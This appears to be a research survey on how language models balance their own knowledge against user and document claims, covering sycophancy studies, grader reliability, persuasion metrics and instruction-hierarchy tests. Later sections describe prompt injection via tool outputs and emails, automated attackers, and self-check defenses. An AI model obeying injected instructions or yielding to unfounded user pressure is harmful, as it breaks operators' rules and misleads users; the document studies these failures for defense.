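GPT-5.2 had the largest drop on the own-belief task. Its accuracy was 89.2% with a passage that agreed with it, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one. GPT-5.5 did much better under a similar instruction, giving the document's answer to only 5 of 100 questions. They are different models, but the tests also differed in ways that could explain much of the gap. Jeripity Venkata's prompt included the warning about errors, and its documents were single sentences with wrong answers drawn at random,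 some of them absurd. Sun and colleagues gave no warning in this task, used passages with real support, and included the rival answer among the choices. GPT-5.2 regained some of its accuracy when the passages were implausible, which suggests that plausibility accounts for much of its drop.

The screening may also have contributed. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that models tend to agree with whatever a yes/no question proposes, and that asking in several phrasings reduces this tendency without removing it, so some of the recorded beliefs may have been weak. A model that switched answers had failed to ignore the passage, but it hadn't necessarily become wrong about the world, because the datasets accept both answers.

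More forceful wording did not fix the problem. Sun and colleagues tested two of the models with instructions ranging from "try to answer" to "you MUST strictly and exclusively use". On the own-belief task with plausible contradictions, Mistral-7B scored 18.5% with the weak wording, 15.3% with a neutral version and 23.1% with the strong one. OLMo2-7B's average score across all tasks fell from 45.2 to 30.8 under the strongest wording. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) also found that instructions only partly shifted a model's behavior. Telling Qwen3-8B to rely on its parametric knowledge raised the estimated share of that knowledge's influence on its answers from 45.6% to 60.0%.

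### Adding an explanation or repeating the passage

Sun and colleagues also tried to make the contradicting passage more persuasive by adding an explanation of why its answer was right. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy then rose from 70.2% to 85.5% on the passage-only task but fell from 25.7% to 4.1% on the own-belief task. The explanation made the model rely more on the passage in both tasks, which is an improvement only if the user wants the passage's answer.

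Because explanations also make a passage longer, Sun and colleagues repeated the original passage, as a control, until it was about as long as the explained version. Repetition also improved answers on the passage-only task, and it pulled models away from their prior beliefs less than explanations did. Its effect was clearest with two conflicting passages. Among failed answers, repeating the rival passage cut the share that gave only the answer matching the model's prior belief from 37.4% to 14.6%, and raised the share that gave only the rival answer from 23.1% to 48.1%. Explaining the rival passage left both shares almost unchanged. Sun and colleagues attribute the shift partly to a tendency to choose whichever answer appears more often, which would make repetition a poor way to help a model weigh evidence.

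The models were worse at reporting a disagreement than at taking a side. In the task with two passages, the prompt asked for a view covering both, even if they contradicted each other. When the contradictions were plausible, four of the five open models selected exactly the two right answers in fewer than 2% of cases, and Qwen2.5-14B did so in 10.2%. The models did even worse when they had to combine one passage with their own knowledge, but those low scores are partly due to the prompt's wording, which never clearly asked for both views.

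### Models that grade answers

Researchers often have one model grade another's answers against a reference. The grader is also being told which source to rely on, since it must accept the reference whatever it knows about the subject. Sun and colleagues told GPT-4o not to fact-check and to assume that the reference was correct, then compared its grades with those of two people on 50 examples. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.90 between the two people and averaged 0.79 between GPT-4o and the people.

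In one disagreement, the question was whether a person can treat a toothache at home without seeing a dentist, and the reference answer was yes. The graded answer also said yes but repeated a passage recommending sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. That would be a sensible reply to a patient, but the instructions called for a different grade.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the test had only 50 examples. Sun and colleagues suggest that stronger models may make worse graders, citing GPT-5.2's large drop on the own-belief task. But GPT-5.2 relied on the supplied text too much in that task, whereas the GPT-4o grader relied on it too little. The passage-only task gives a better reason for concern, because GPT-5.2's accuracy there was about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with passages it agreed with.

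### Rules for when to fall back on another source

Users don't always want a single source. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?*, tested three rules that also cover what to do when the preferred source fails:

- **Context only:** use relevant information from the documents even if it is incorrect, and otherwise reply "I don't know".
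- **Context first:** use relevant information from the documents even if it is incorrect, and otherwise use parametric knowledge.
- **Memory first:** use parametric knowledge when certain of it, and otherwise use the documents.

The rule came in the system message, so the test applies most directly to a developer's standing instruction. The models were Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion). For each question, the documents included one passage that agreed with the stored answer, included one that contradicted it, or were all irrelevant. The prompt contained up to 32, 64 or 1,000 documents, depending on the dataset.

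No model got more than 50% of the questions right overall, and the smaller Llama scored close to zero on some tests. But a question counted as right only if the model answered it correctly under all three rules with all three kinds of documents. A model that was right 92% of the time in each of these nine combinations, with independent errors, would score 47%.

The two model families responded differently to the context-only rule. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, Qwen2.5 scored almost 20 points higher under this rule than under the other two when a passage contradicted the stored answer. Llama 3.1 scored up to 10.2 points lower. Wu and colleagues suggest that Llama depends more on context, while Qwen uses its parametric knowledge when allowed to. This could explain Qwen's gain, but it doesn't seem to explain Llama's drop, because a model that depends on context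 should find the context-only rule easy.

The context-only rule also lowered scores when retrieval worked. When the passage agreed with the stored answer, Qwen2.5-7B scored up to 12.1 points lower under this rule than under the others, and Llama-3.1-8B scored up to 4.1 points lower. Wu and colleagues examined samples of 100 questions that a model answered wrongly only under this rule. In 52% to 98% of these errors, depending on the model and dataset, the model replied "I don't know". The right answer was in the documents, but the models apparently didn't recognize it as usable.

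Under the context-only rule, the correct reply was "I don't know" when every document was irrelevant. Llama's accuracy fell by up to 60.1 points as the number of documents grew, while Qwen's barely changed. An instruction about which source to use may therefore work with one passage but fail with dozens, depending on the model.

The other two rules allowed models to ignore irrelevant documents and use their own knowledge, but the models often failed to do so. When one model was given a single document and asked whether plants make food by "photosynthesis or moonthesis", it replied "No". With 1,000 documents, it explained photosynthesis correctly. Wu and colleagues call this laziness, meaning that the model stops searching a long prompt and falls back on its own knowledge. The correct reply was also longer and broke the instruction to give only a short answer in a fixed format, so the model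 may have done better because it had room to reason.

### When the request names no source

Most everyday requests don't mention a source. Wang, Chu and colleagues studied this case in *MisleadQA* (2026) by testing six open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families, with Qwen3's reasoning mode turned off. Each of the 959 multiple-choice questions included an "insufficient information" option, so the models weren't forced to choose between a passage and what they knew. On questions the models had answered correctly without a passage, a single false passage made them switch to its answer in 75.4% of cases.

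True passages could also mislead the models. For example, the question might ask for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, while the passage correctly gives the figure for 2016. Models switched to the wrong answer in 29.3% of these cases, even though the passage stated the date, place or subject it applied to.

Adding a passage with the right answer reduced switching to 0.9% when the misleading passage was true but about something else, and to 21.0% when it was false. Models chose the false passage's answer in 38.1% of cases when that passage came first and 3.9% when the correct passage came first. A user who gives no instruction about sources may therefore get a different answer depending on how the search tool sorts its results.

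Wang and colleagues then told the models to use only passages that applied to the question and to abstain otherwise. This roughly halved the errors caused by true passages about something else, but mainly because the models abstained far more often. Accuracy fell even when the correct passage was present. Part of the difficulty is judging relevance. The models recognized only 62.4% of these passages as not applying when asked directly in a separate task on 200 of the questions. Even on questions where they had recognized the mismatch, they chose the misleading answer 20.3% of the time when given that passage alone and no instruction.

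## Measuring the weight of user claims, document claims and the model's knowledge

Most of the results so far are based on the context-following rate. *ClashEval* also separated correct passages from incorrect ones.

In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, a model's closed-book answer conflicts with a document's answer, and every reply gives one of the two. The closed-book answer is right on 50 questions, and the document is right on the other 50. Model A adopts 5 of the document's wrong answers and 45 of its right ones. Model B adopts 25 of each.

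| | Follows wrong document, of 50 | Follows right document, of 50 | Context-following rate | Keeps a correct answer | Adopts a correct claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 45 | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Model B | 25 | 25 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Both models follow the document half the time, but A ends with 90 correct answers and B with 50, which is what B would get by choosing at random. The last two columns show the difference between them: the share of correct closed-book answers that a model keeps when a claim contradicts them, and the share of wrong closed-book answers that it gives up for a correct claim. The context-following rate also depends on the mix of correct and wrong documents. If 90 of the 100 documents were wrong, A's rate would fall from 50% to 18%, even though A had not changed.

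Research on how people use AI advice relies on the same distinction. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats this as signal detection, where the hit rate H is the proportion of correct advice people accept and the false-alarm rate F is the proportion of incorrect advice they accept. The standard formulas are d′ = z(H) − z(F) for discrimination and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)] for bias, where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Model A has a d′ of 2.56 and model B has a d′ of zero. Both have a c of zero; a negative c would mean a general readiness to accept claims, whether correct or incorrect.

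These measures don't account for the consequences of each error. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models decisions about working with an unreliable partner and stated the costs, so that the best action could be calculated. Across 36 pairs of histories that differed in their evidence about the partner, Claude Sonnet 5 was always right about whether to change its choice between the two histories. But it chose the best action in both histories in only 86.1% of pairs, partly because it bought more protection than the evidence justified. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best action in both histories in every pair.

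### How far a passage moves the probabilities

Counting answers also misses any influence too weak to change the answer. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 90% and "Lyon" 10%, and a false sentence changes these to 60% and 40%. The most likely answer is still "Paris", so the context-following rate doesn't reflect the shift.

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed two scores based on the probabilities. The persuasion score of a context c, for a question q about a particular person, place or thing, is

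ψ(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) · log [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

The sum runs over all possible answers a. Each term compares an answer's probability with the context to its probability without it, weighted by the probability with the context. This sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and it is zero when the context doesn't change the probabilities. In the example it is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

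The susceptibility score averages persuasion over many contexts, weighted by how probable each one is:

χ(q) = Σ_c p(c) · ψ(c, q)

Persuasion describes a passage, while susceptibility describes how easily passages in general move the model on one question.

Du and colleagues computed both scores for six Pythia models on 122 question topics, each with 600 contexts and 100 names (50 real and 50 invented). In Pythia-6.9B, susceptibility was significantly lower for real names than for invented ones on 73 of the 122 topics when the questions were open, and on 61 when they were yes/no. Susceptibility also fell as a name and its answer appeared together more often in the training data, but the correlation was weak (−0.23).

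The scores agree only partly with the answers models give. For open questions, on 59% of topics, contexts that made the model switch to their answer had significantly higher persuasion scores than contexts that left its answer unchanged. For yes/no questions, this was true on 34% of topics. Du and colleagues used only the probabilities of the next token, so the scores can't distinguish between two answers that begin with the same token. Susceptibility also depends on which contexts the researchers sample.

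A larger problem is that persuasion measures how much a context shifts the model's answer probabilities, but not which answer it favors. If a model starts at 50% each for Paris and Lyon, a sentence that raises Paris to 80% and one that raises Lyon to 80% both score 0.19 nats. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) fixed this with a targeted score, which in its simplest form is the change in the probability of one chosen answer. With Lyon as the target, the two sentences score −0.3 and +0.3. Researchers still have to know which answer is right to tell whether a sentence helped.

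### User claims and document claims in one prompt

Users make claims as well as requests. A statement like "I think the answer is a bank" offers evidence about a fact, whereas "use only the document" is an instruction. The weight a claim deserves depends on how much the user is likely to know about the subject. Claims and requests can be hard to tell apart in conversation, because a person who states an opinion may also want agreement.

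Researchers call it sycophancy when a model yields to a user without good reason. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) sets two conditions for avoiding it. The model's answers must not change when the user merely asserts authority, and they must change when the evidence does. A model that ignored its whole prompt would meet only the first condition. The first condition is strict, since a real expert's opinion is some evidence.

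In the study that tested source instructions on Qwen3-8B, Li and colleagues also put user claims and document claims in the same prompts. They tested 27 models: two from the GPT-4o family, eight from Llama 3 and 3.1, and 17 from Qwen3, counting its thinking and non-thinking modes separately. The multiple-choice questions included 1,221 about everyday situations from CommonsenseQA and 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

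Each question appeared in 13 variants. One was the question alone, and four added a single claim, either correct or wrong, from the user or a document. The other eight contained both a user claim and a document claim, in every combination of correct and wrong and in both orders. The plainest claims, "The answer is bank, I assume" and "The answer is bank, documents say," differed only in attribution. No actual document was present, so the experiment measures the effect of how one sentence is labeled.

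Li and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the log of the odds of a correct answer:

log[p/(1 − p)] = β₀ + β_P·P + δ_U·U + β_U·U·U⁺ + δ_D·D + β_D·D·D⁺

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and P is 1 if the closed-book answer was correct. U is 1 if the user made a claim, and U⁺ is 1 if that claim was correct. D and D⁺ are defined the same way for documents. Exponentiating the coefficients gives odds ratios. The model's own knowledge multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^β_P, a correct user claim by e^(δ_U + β_U), and a correct document claim by e^(δ_D + β_D).

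For GPT-4o-mini on CommonsenseQA, the odds ratios were 33.82 for the model's own knowledge, 12.13 for user claims and 18.36 for document claims. Li and colleagues divide each by their total. The share for the model's own knowledge, which they call self-reliance, is 33.82/64.31, or 52.6%. The user-to-document ratio is 12.13/18.36, or 0.66, where a value below 1 means documents had more influence. The practical gap is smaller than 0.66 may suggest. If the model had a 20% chance of answering correctly without a claim, a correct user claim would raise it to 75% and a correct document claim to 82%.

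The 52.6% for the model's own knowledge is harder to interpret. It is a share of the sum of three odds ratios, not a share of answers, and that sum has no clear meaning because odds ratios combine by multiplying. Calculating the share from their logarithms instead would give 39%. The odds ratios also have different baselines, since the one for own knowledge compares a correct closed-book answer with a wrong one, while the other two compare a correct claim with no claim. In addition, each regression includes the bare question, where the outcome and the closed-book answer are the same thing, and this inflates the figure for own knowledge.

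For safety, the main gap is that these odds ratios don't measure the harm from a wrong claim. The regression estimates that effect as e^δ_U and e^δ_D, but the reliance percentages leave it out. Two models could gain equally from correct documents and differ greatly in how often false ones mislead them. Li and colleagues' separate analysis of probabilities suggests that the omitted effect is large. On CommonsenseQA, correct claims raised the log-probability of the right answer by about 2 bits on average, and wrong claims lowered it by 7.3 bits, which divides the probability by about 160. Correct claims had less room to raise the probability because the models already knew most of the answers.

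### A preference for documents that depends on wording and order

Document claims outweighed user claims in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and dataset. The user-to-document ratio averaged 0.895 and ranged from 0.43 for Qwen3-4B in thinking mode to 1.55 for the Llama3.1-70B base model, both on CommonsenseQA. Post-training shifted weight toward documents, lowering the average ratio from 0.95 to 0.84 in the Qwen3 models and from 1.19 to 0.85 in the Llama models, which changed from favoring users to favoring documents.

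The preference nearly disappeared when the claims read more naturally. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o write sentences that worked each answer into the question's scenario while still naming the source. The average ratio then rose from about 0.85 to 0.97 on CommonsenseQA and from 0.84 to 0.99 on GSM8K.

The order of the claims mattered more than their source labels. On CommonsenseQA, when the user's claim came last, just before the question, the median share of reliance was 29.1% for the user and 21.7% for the document. When the document's claim came last, the shares were 19.9% for the user and 35.8% for the document. The headline ratios average over both orders, so they don't show this reversal.

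Other labels have stronger effects. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that models moved further toward an answer attributed to human experts than toward the same answer attributed to friends or other language models. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found a consistent ranking of sources by credibility across 13 models, but repeating a claim from a less credible source could overturn that ranking.

Whether a claim appears in a tool result or in ordinary text may matter less than how it is labeled. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, gave Claude Opus 5 a made-up item with a false color code and allowed it to abstain. The model gave the false code in 57 of 60 trials when the code was in a tool result, and in all 60 when it was in ordinary text in the same user turn. Both rates were near the maximum, so a difference would have been hard to detect. The model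 also had no knowledge of its own that could contradict the claim.

### Impressionable models and what fine-tuning changed

In Li and colleagues' prompts with a single claim, models on average kept 31% to 41% of their correct answers when given a wrong claim and adopted 78% to 90% of correct claims when they had been wrong, depending on the dataset and the source. Li and colleagues call a model "impressionable" if it keeps fewer than half of its correct answers and adopts at least half of the correct claims, which was true of between 66.7% and 96.3% of the models. They call a model "selective" if both rates are at least half. This threshold is low enough that the invented model B, which does no better than chance, would meet it.

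Fine-tuning moved two impressionable models into the selective group. One version was trained only on bare questions, and the other on a mixture in which 70% of examples included claims, some of them wrong. The table gives averages over both datasets.

| Model and training | Keeps a correct answer | Adopts a correct claim | Accuracy with wrong claims | Accuracy with correct claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
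| Llama3-8B-Instruct, original | 25% | 86% | 16.1% | 93.6% |
| Bare questions | 38% | 79% | 27.3% | 90.4% |
| Mixture | 59% | 65% | 44.3% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 18% | 92% | 10.7% | 96.7% |
| Bare questions | 31% | 88% | 21.4% | 96.7% |
| Mixture | 67% | 65% | 51.7% | 89.6% |

Much of the gain is greater resistance to all claims, though Li and colleagues describe it as better discrimination. Qwen3-8B kept far more correct answers but also rejected far more corrections. In signal-detection terms, its d′ rose from about 0.5 to 0.8, while its bias went from −1.2, a strong readiness to accept any claim, to about zero. These figures exclude replies that gave a third answer. Both changes help when many claims are false, but the original model does better when nearly all claims are correct.

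Scores on two general tests, MMLU-Pro and the hardest MATH problems, changed by about two points at most, so the training did little damage to other abilities. The fine-tuned models were tested on new questions, but these came from the same two datasets and used the same kinds of claims as the training questions. It is unclear whether the models would resist a long, false web page.

The results for source instructions show why the two rates should be interpreted in light of the user's request. When Li and colleagues told Qwen3-8B in thinking mode to use only its own knowledge and ignore all statements, it kept 56.5% of its correct answers, up from 45.3%, and accepted correct claims as often as before. They count this as an improvement in reliability, and it is one for a user who wants the right answer. But a model that followed the instruction would have ignored the correct claims too.

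### Long evidence and a user who disputes it

*Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) tested models with evidence longer than one sentence. It used 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment, whose expert authors rate their confidence in each claim as very high, high, medium or low. The researchers asked 19 open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to choose the rating. The prompts gave four levels of detail: the claim alone, then the supporting evidence, then gaps in the research, and finally the experts' explanation of their confidence. Each level came with either a neutral request or one of three kinds of user pressure, making 16 conditions.

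When the prompt contained only the claim, Mistral-7B chose the experts' rating 52.9% of the time after a neutral request and 4.3% of the time when the user said that researchers disagreed. Under that pressure, adding evidence raised its accuracy to 38.1%, and including the full text raised it to 58.6%. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy under the same pressure fell from 28.3% with the claim alone to 19.4% with evidence and research gaps, possibly because the gaps made the user's doubts look justified. Its accuracy rose only to 49.6% with the full text, which explains the experts' rating.

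These results don't contradict Li and colleagues' finding that documents usually outweigh users, because the users' messages were different. The pressure prompts in the appendix all end with "Please rate it accordingly", so a model that answered "low" may have obeyed the user without accepting the claim.

The mix of correct answers also makes the scores hard to interpret. The experts rated 53.9% of the claims "high", so a model that always chose "high" would score 53.9% under any pressure. The smallest model, Gemma-3-270M, scored 54.2% both with and without an appeal to authority, but this could come from choosing "high" almost every time rather than from robustness. Mistral's neutral score of 52.9% is no better than always choosing "high", so its large drop under pressure doesn't show that the pressure overrode knowledge it had.

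### Scoring rules that change the result

Li et al. and Koneru et al. read the model's choice from the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters. This avoids the errors that come from searching a reply for a name, but it usually prevents the model from reasoning before it answers.

In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) tested how four small open models responded when a user questioned their answers by saying, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B had up to 96 tokens to respond before choosing a final letter, it abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points. With up to 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. Lee shows that the challenge raises accuracy when a model's initial accuracy is below c/(c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers it corrects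 and k is the share of right answers it abandons. Qwen3-4B's initial accuracy was 66%, and the threshold was 59% with short replies and 76% with long ones.

OLMo-2 7B never changed its answer when it had to choose a letter immediately, but it abandoned 19.7% of its correct answers when it could reply in full. It opened 80% of its full replies with a concession such as "You're right", so a scorer who read only the opening words would greatly overstate how often it changed its answer. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found such ambiguity in several languages, with agreeable phrasing around corrections. The paper labels phrases within a reply instead of giving the whole reply one label.

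The wording of the user's message also affects the model's reply. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) compared objections that named an answer with objections that didn't. Naming one raised the share of replies that matched the user's answer by 14 to 49 percentage points across five combinations of model and task. Lee's challenge names no answer, while Li and colleagues' user claims do, so the two studies' rates aren't comparable. Gupta and colleagues also sampled 20 replies per question, because a model that yields to the user in 20% of samples can appear never to yield if researchers look only at its most likely reply.

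A language model used as a grader can override the reference answer with its own knowledge far more often than the earlier small test of GPT-4o suggested. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers with false ones and checked whether judges still graded by them. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, largely because it rejected answers that matched the false reference. Such a judge would undercount the cases where a model followed a false document. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets.

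Measuring both rates also requires testing the model's prior knowledge. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reserves the term "true sycophancy" for cases in which a model first answered correctly and then changed its answer under pressure, and counts the rest separately. The separation matters because, as *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found, models yield more often when their original answer was wrong. Some correct answers are still lucky guesses, since a random guess on a five-option CommonsenseQA question is right one time in five. Keeping only confident answers removes many of these cases, but in Lee's experiment, Qwen3-4B still abandoned 11.3% of the correct answers to which it had assigned at least 90% probability.

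## Tests with conflicting instructions

A retrieved document can contain instructions as well as claims. The companies that train models publish rules for when a model should follow these instructions. Most rely on an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of whose instructions take priority when they conflict.

### The developers' rules

OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions in the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by system messages, developer messages and user messages. Guidelines rank below these and are defaults that context alone can override. Tool outputs, file attachments and quoted text have no authority by default, even inside a user's message, and the model must treat any instructions in them as information. When two instructions of the same rank conflict, the later one takes priority.

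Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) has a similar rule for documents, search results and tool results. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them, but decide what to do based on guidance from the parties it works for (Anthropic, the business running the product, and the user). Claude may trust the output of a well-established programming tool and doubt a low-quality website, but it should not treat instructions from either as commands.

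Under OpenAI's rules, however, a user can give a document authority, either explicitly, by telling the model to follow it, or implicitly. Someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature normally expects it to follow the project's README and AGENTS files, where maintainers leave instructions for people and coding agents. The model has to judge what the user would want. OpenAI considers an AGENTS file in the current project more trustworthy than a stray file in a downloads folder, and gives a random web page no trust. The model should follow instructions that are clearly intended and low-risk, ignore unrelated ones, and ask first if an instruction might be intended but could do serious harm. In the remaining cases, it should make its best guess and tell the user that it did.

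Quoted text can also have partial authority. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop's developer gives the assistant a customer's saved preferences and tells it to use them for style only. The preferences include ending each reply with a thank-you line and granting any shipping discount the customer requests. The assistant should refuse free shipping but include the thank-you line. OpenAI counts leaving out that line as a violation too, so a model can't comply by ignoring all quoted text.

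OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update to the Spec, but the changes they name concern other subjects, such as teenagers and false premises. Both companies present their rules as aims. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's production models do not yet fully follow the Spec, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

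### A style guide and a request for bullet points

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarize a report. The search tool returns the report together with the company's style guide, which calls for full paragraphs and British spelling. Applying OpenAI's rules to four versions of the request gives these results:

| The user's request | Format | Spelling |
|---|---|---|
| "Summarize the report in three bullet points." | Bullet points | The model's default |
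| "Summarize the report and follow our style guide." | Paragraphs | British |
| "Follow our style guide, but use three bullet points." | Bullet points | British |
| "List the rules in our style guide." | A list of the rules | The model's default |

The guide is the same in all four cases. In the first it has no authority, and in the last the user only asks about it. In the third, the user adopts the guide but asks for bullet points, which overrides the guide on format but leaves its spelling rule in force. The result would be the same if the user asked for bullet points in a later message.

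The first case is less clear-cut if the company set up the assistant to write in its house style. The employee may expect British spelling without asking for it, as a programmer expects an assistant to follow the project's files. The assistant should still use bullet points, because the employee explicitly asked for them. If the style guide also included an instruction to email each summary to someone, a request to follow the guide's style would not clearly cover that instruction, and the model should at least ask before sending anything.

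As with factual claims, a fair test needs both requests where the model should ignore the document's instructions and requests where it should follow them, because a model that ignored every document would pass on the first kind and fail on the second.

### Where compliance fails

OpenAI tests its models against the whole Spec with short conversations, some of which include tool messages. Each conversation has its own rubric explaining what compliance means. OpenAI uses 596 prompts for 225 specific points in the Spec, an average of fewer than three per point. That is enough to find broad gaps, but not to measure how reliably a model handles one kind of conflict.

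A low score also doesn't show what went wrong. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, divide the task into three stages: identifying the relevant instructions, resolving any conflict between them by rank, and carrying out the result in the reply.

The first stage is difficult because the same text can be an instruction in one conversation and information in another. In one example, a system message forbids sharing project details outside the company, and an outsider emails to ask when the next model will be released. If the user wants a summary of new emails, the assistant only needs to report the question. If the user wants the assistant to respond to new emails, the question becomes an implied instruction to give the release date, which conflicts with the system message.

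For the second stage, let I(C) be all the instructions in a context C, and let ℓᵢ be the rank of the message that instruction i came from. Kariyappa and Suh rank system messages first, then user messages, conversation history and tool outputs. The model should follow the set

A(C) = { i ∈ I(C) : no j ∈ I(C) both outranks i (ℓⱼ ≻ ℓᵢ) and conflicts with i }

An instruction applies unless it conflicts with a higher-ranked one. It also counts as conflicting if it goes beyond what a higher-ranked source has authorized. Otherwise, a model would have to obey any web page command that nobody had forbidden.

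Kariyappa and Suh adapted the IHEval test to find out where models fail. The system message sets a rule, and the final user message contradicts it. In 541 examples, the rule concerns something easy to check, such as capitalization or the number of bullet points. In another 1,860, it concerns safety, such as keeping a phrase secret. The researchers inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the rule and the contradicting message, and a program checked each reply. When a reply broke the rule, an evaluator compared it with the model's reasoning trace and recorded the first stage that had failed.

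Failures generally became more common as more exchanges separated the two instructions, especially on the formatting rules. When no exchanges separated them, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's failures on those rules were mostly failures to resolve the conflict. With more exchanges, its traces increasingly omitted or misstated the system's rule, which counts as a failure of identification. Gemma-4-31B-IT shifted in the same direction but failed less often overall.

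The safety rules produced a different pattern. Gemma remained highly compliant at every length. Qwen failed more often, mostly because it identified the instructions but ranked them wrongly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed slightly more often as the conversation grew, mostly at the last stage. For example, a reply may contain a secret word even though the trace includes the rule that the word must not appear there. No single remedy would suit all three models. Reminding a model of the system's rule should help if it has lost track of the rule, but not if both the rule and the correct decision are already in its trace.

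The diagnosis depends on the trace, which may omit information the model could have used. In a separate experiment, Kariyappa and Suh instructed Gemma to respond only in English and then, as the user, asked it to rewrite its last answer in French. Gemma kept to English in 61.7% of cases after one inserted exchange and in none after eight. But when they asked it directly whether the latest message conflicted with a higher-priority instruction, it answered almost perfectly even in the longest conversations. The model could therefore still find the instruction, and a failure of identification may mean only that it does not check for the instruction while answering.

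### Having the model check for conflicts

This gap between answering and checking led Kariyappa and Suh to try a fix that needs no further training, in which the model checks its own work in one of two ways. In the first, a second copy of the model reads the conversation while the main copy starts to answer. If the second copy finds a conflict, the system discards the unfinished answer, adds a warning and starts again. In the second, the model completes a draft, checks it against the higher-ranked instructions, and rewrites it if necessary. The first method adds 17% to the median response time on requests without a conflict, compared with 48% for the second. But only the second can catch a reply that departs from the model's own correct reasoning.

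Checking the model's draft response reduced violations of the formatting rules by 81% to 99% across Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. A fixed reminder of the hierarchy, placed after the user's message, prevented many of them alone. On the safety rules, the reminder sometimes made Claude perform worse, and many failures remained with both methods. The checker often accepted refusals that quoted the phrase they were supposed to protect.

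The gains were smaller against an automated attacker that adjusted its messages after each attempt. For GPT-5.3, checking the input reduced successful attacks by 45% and checking the draft by 30%. The input check had raised an alarm in nearly all the attacks that still succeeded, so the model had broken the rule despite detecting the conflict and receiving a warning.

Nearly all these experiments set the system message against the user. Kariyappa and Suh also ran a smaller test on simulated agent tasks in which tool outputs contained malicious instructions. Gemma's failure rate fell from 3.69% to zero with either check, and it remained as useful for its actual tasks. GPT-5.3 and Claude rarely failed even without a check. These results are encouraging for security, but they don't show whether a model would follow a style guide when the user asked it to, because a model that refused every instruction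 in every document would also have resisted all the attacks.

### More ranks than roles

The formula gives every tool output the same rank, so it treats a company's style guide and an anonymous web page equally. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed role labels are too coarse for agents, which take instructions from many places. A coding agent may receive guidelines from a system message, tool descriptions and several levels of AGENTS files. In a group chat, administrators, moderators and ordinary members all write under the user role. Because models learn the role labels during post-training, an application can't add a new one whenever it needs it.

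Zhang and colleagues instead have the application number each instruction based on its source. The prompt opens with the rule that the instruction with the lowest number takes priority. A company could then rank its style guide below the user's request and above a web page, even if a search tool returned both the guide and the page. Instructions within one message can also have different numbers, which role labels don't allow.

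Their benchmark has 853 tasks that test whether models can apply such a ranking. In the 427 coding tasks, the model must solve a programming problem while following twelve style instructions, many of them incompatible. For example, one might require indentation with two spaces and another with tabs. The instructions have up to twelve ranks, and on average the model should follow six of them. The other 426 tasks come from 46 real agents and have up to seven ranks. On average, they contain about 13 instructions to follow and seven to disregard.

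No model passed half the tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed about 40%. As in the earlier test of fallback rules, a single mistake fails the whole task, so a model that independently satisfied each of six winning instructions 86% of the time would pass only about 40% of the coding tasks. Accuracy also fell as the number of ranks rose, and the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped by more than 8% when only the format of the ranking changed. These two results are better evidence than the low pass rates that ranking itself is difficult.

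The benchmark assigned ranks at random and stated them in the prompt, so it did not test a harder part of the problem, which is working out how much authority a source deserves. An application using this method would have to decide that itself, including whether the user's latest request had given a document more authority than usual.

### Signals inside the model

A model that follows the wrong instruction may have missed the conflict, or it may have detected the conflict and resolved it wrongly. Two studies examined models' internal vectors for evidence of which occurs. Both tested conflicts between a system message and a user message, not between an instruction in a retrieved document and the user's request. Their results may not apply to retrieved documents, because a document, unlike a system or user message, has only the authority that someone else gives it.

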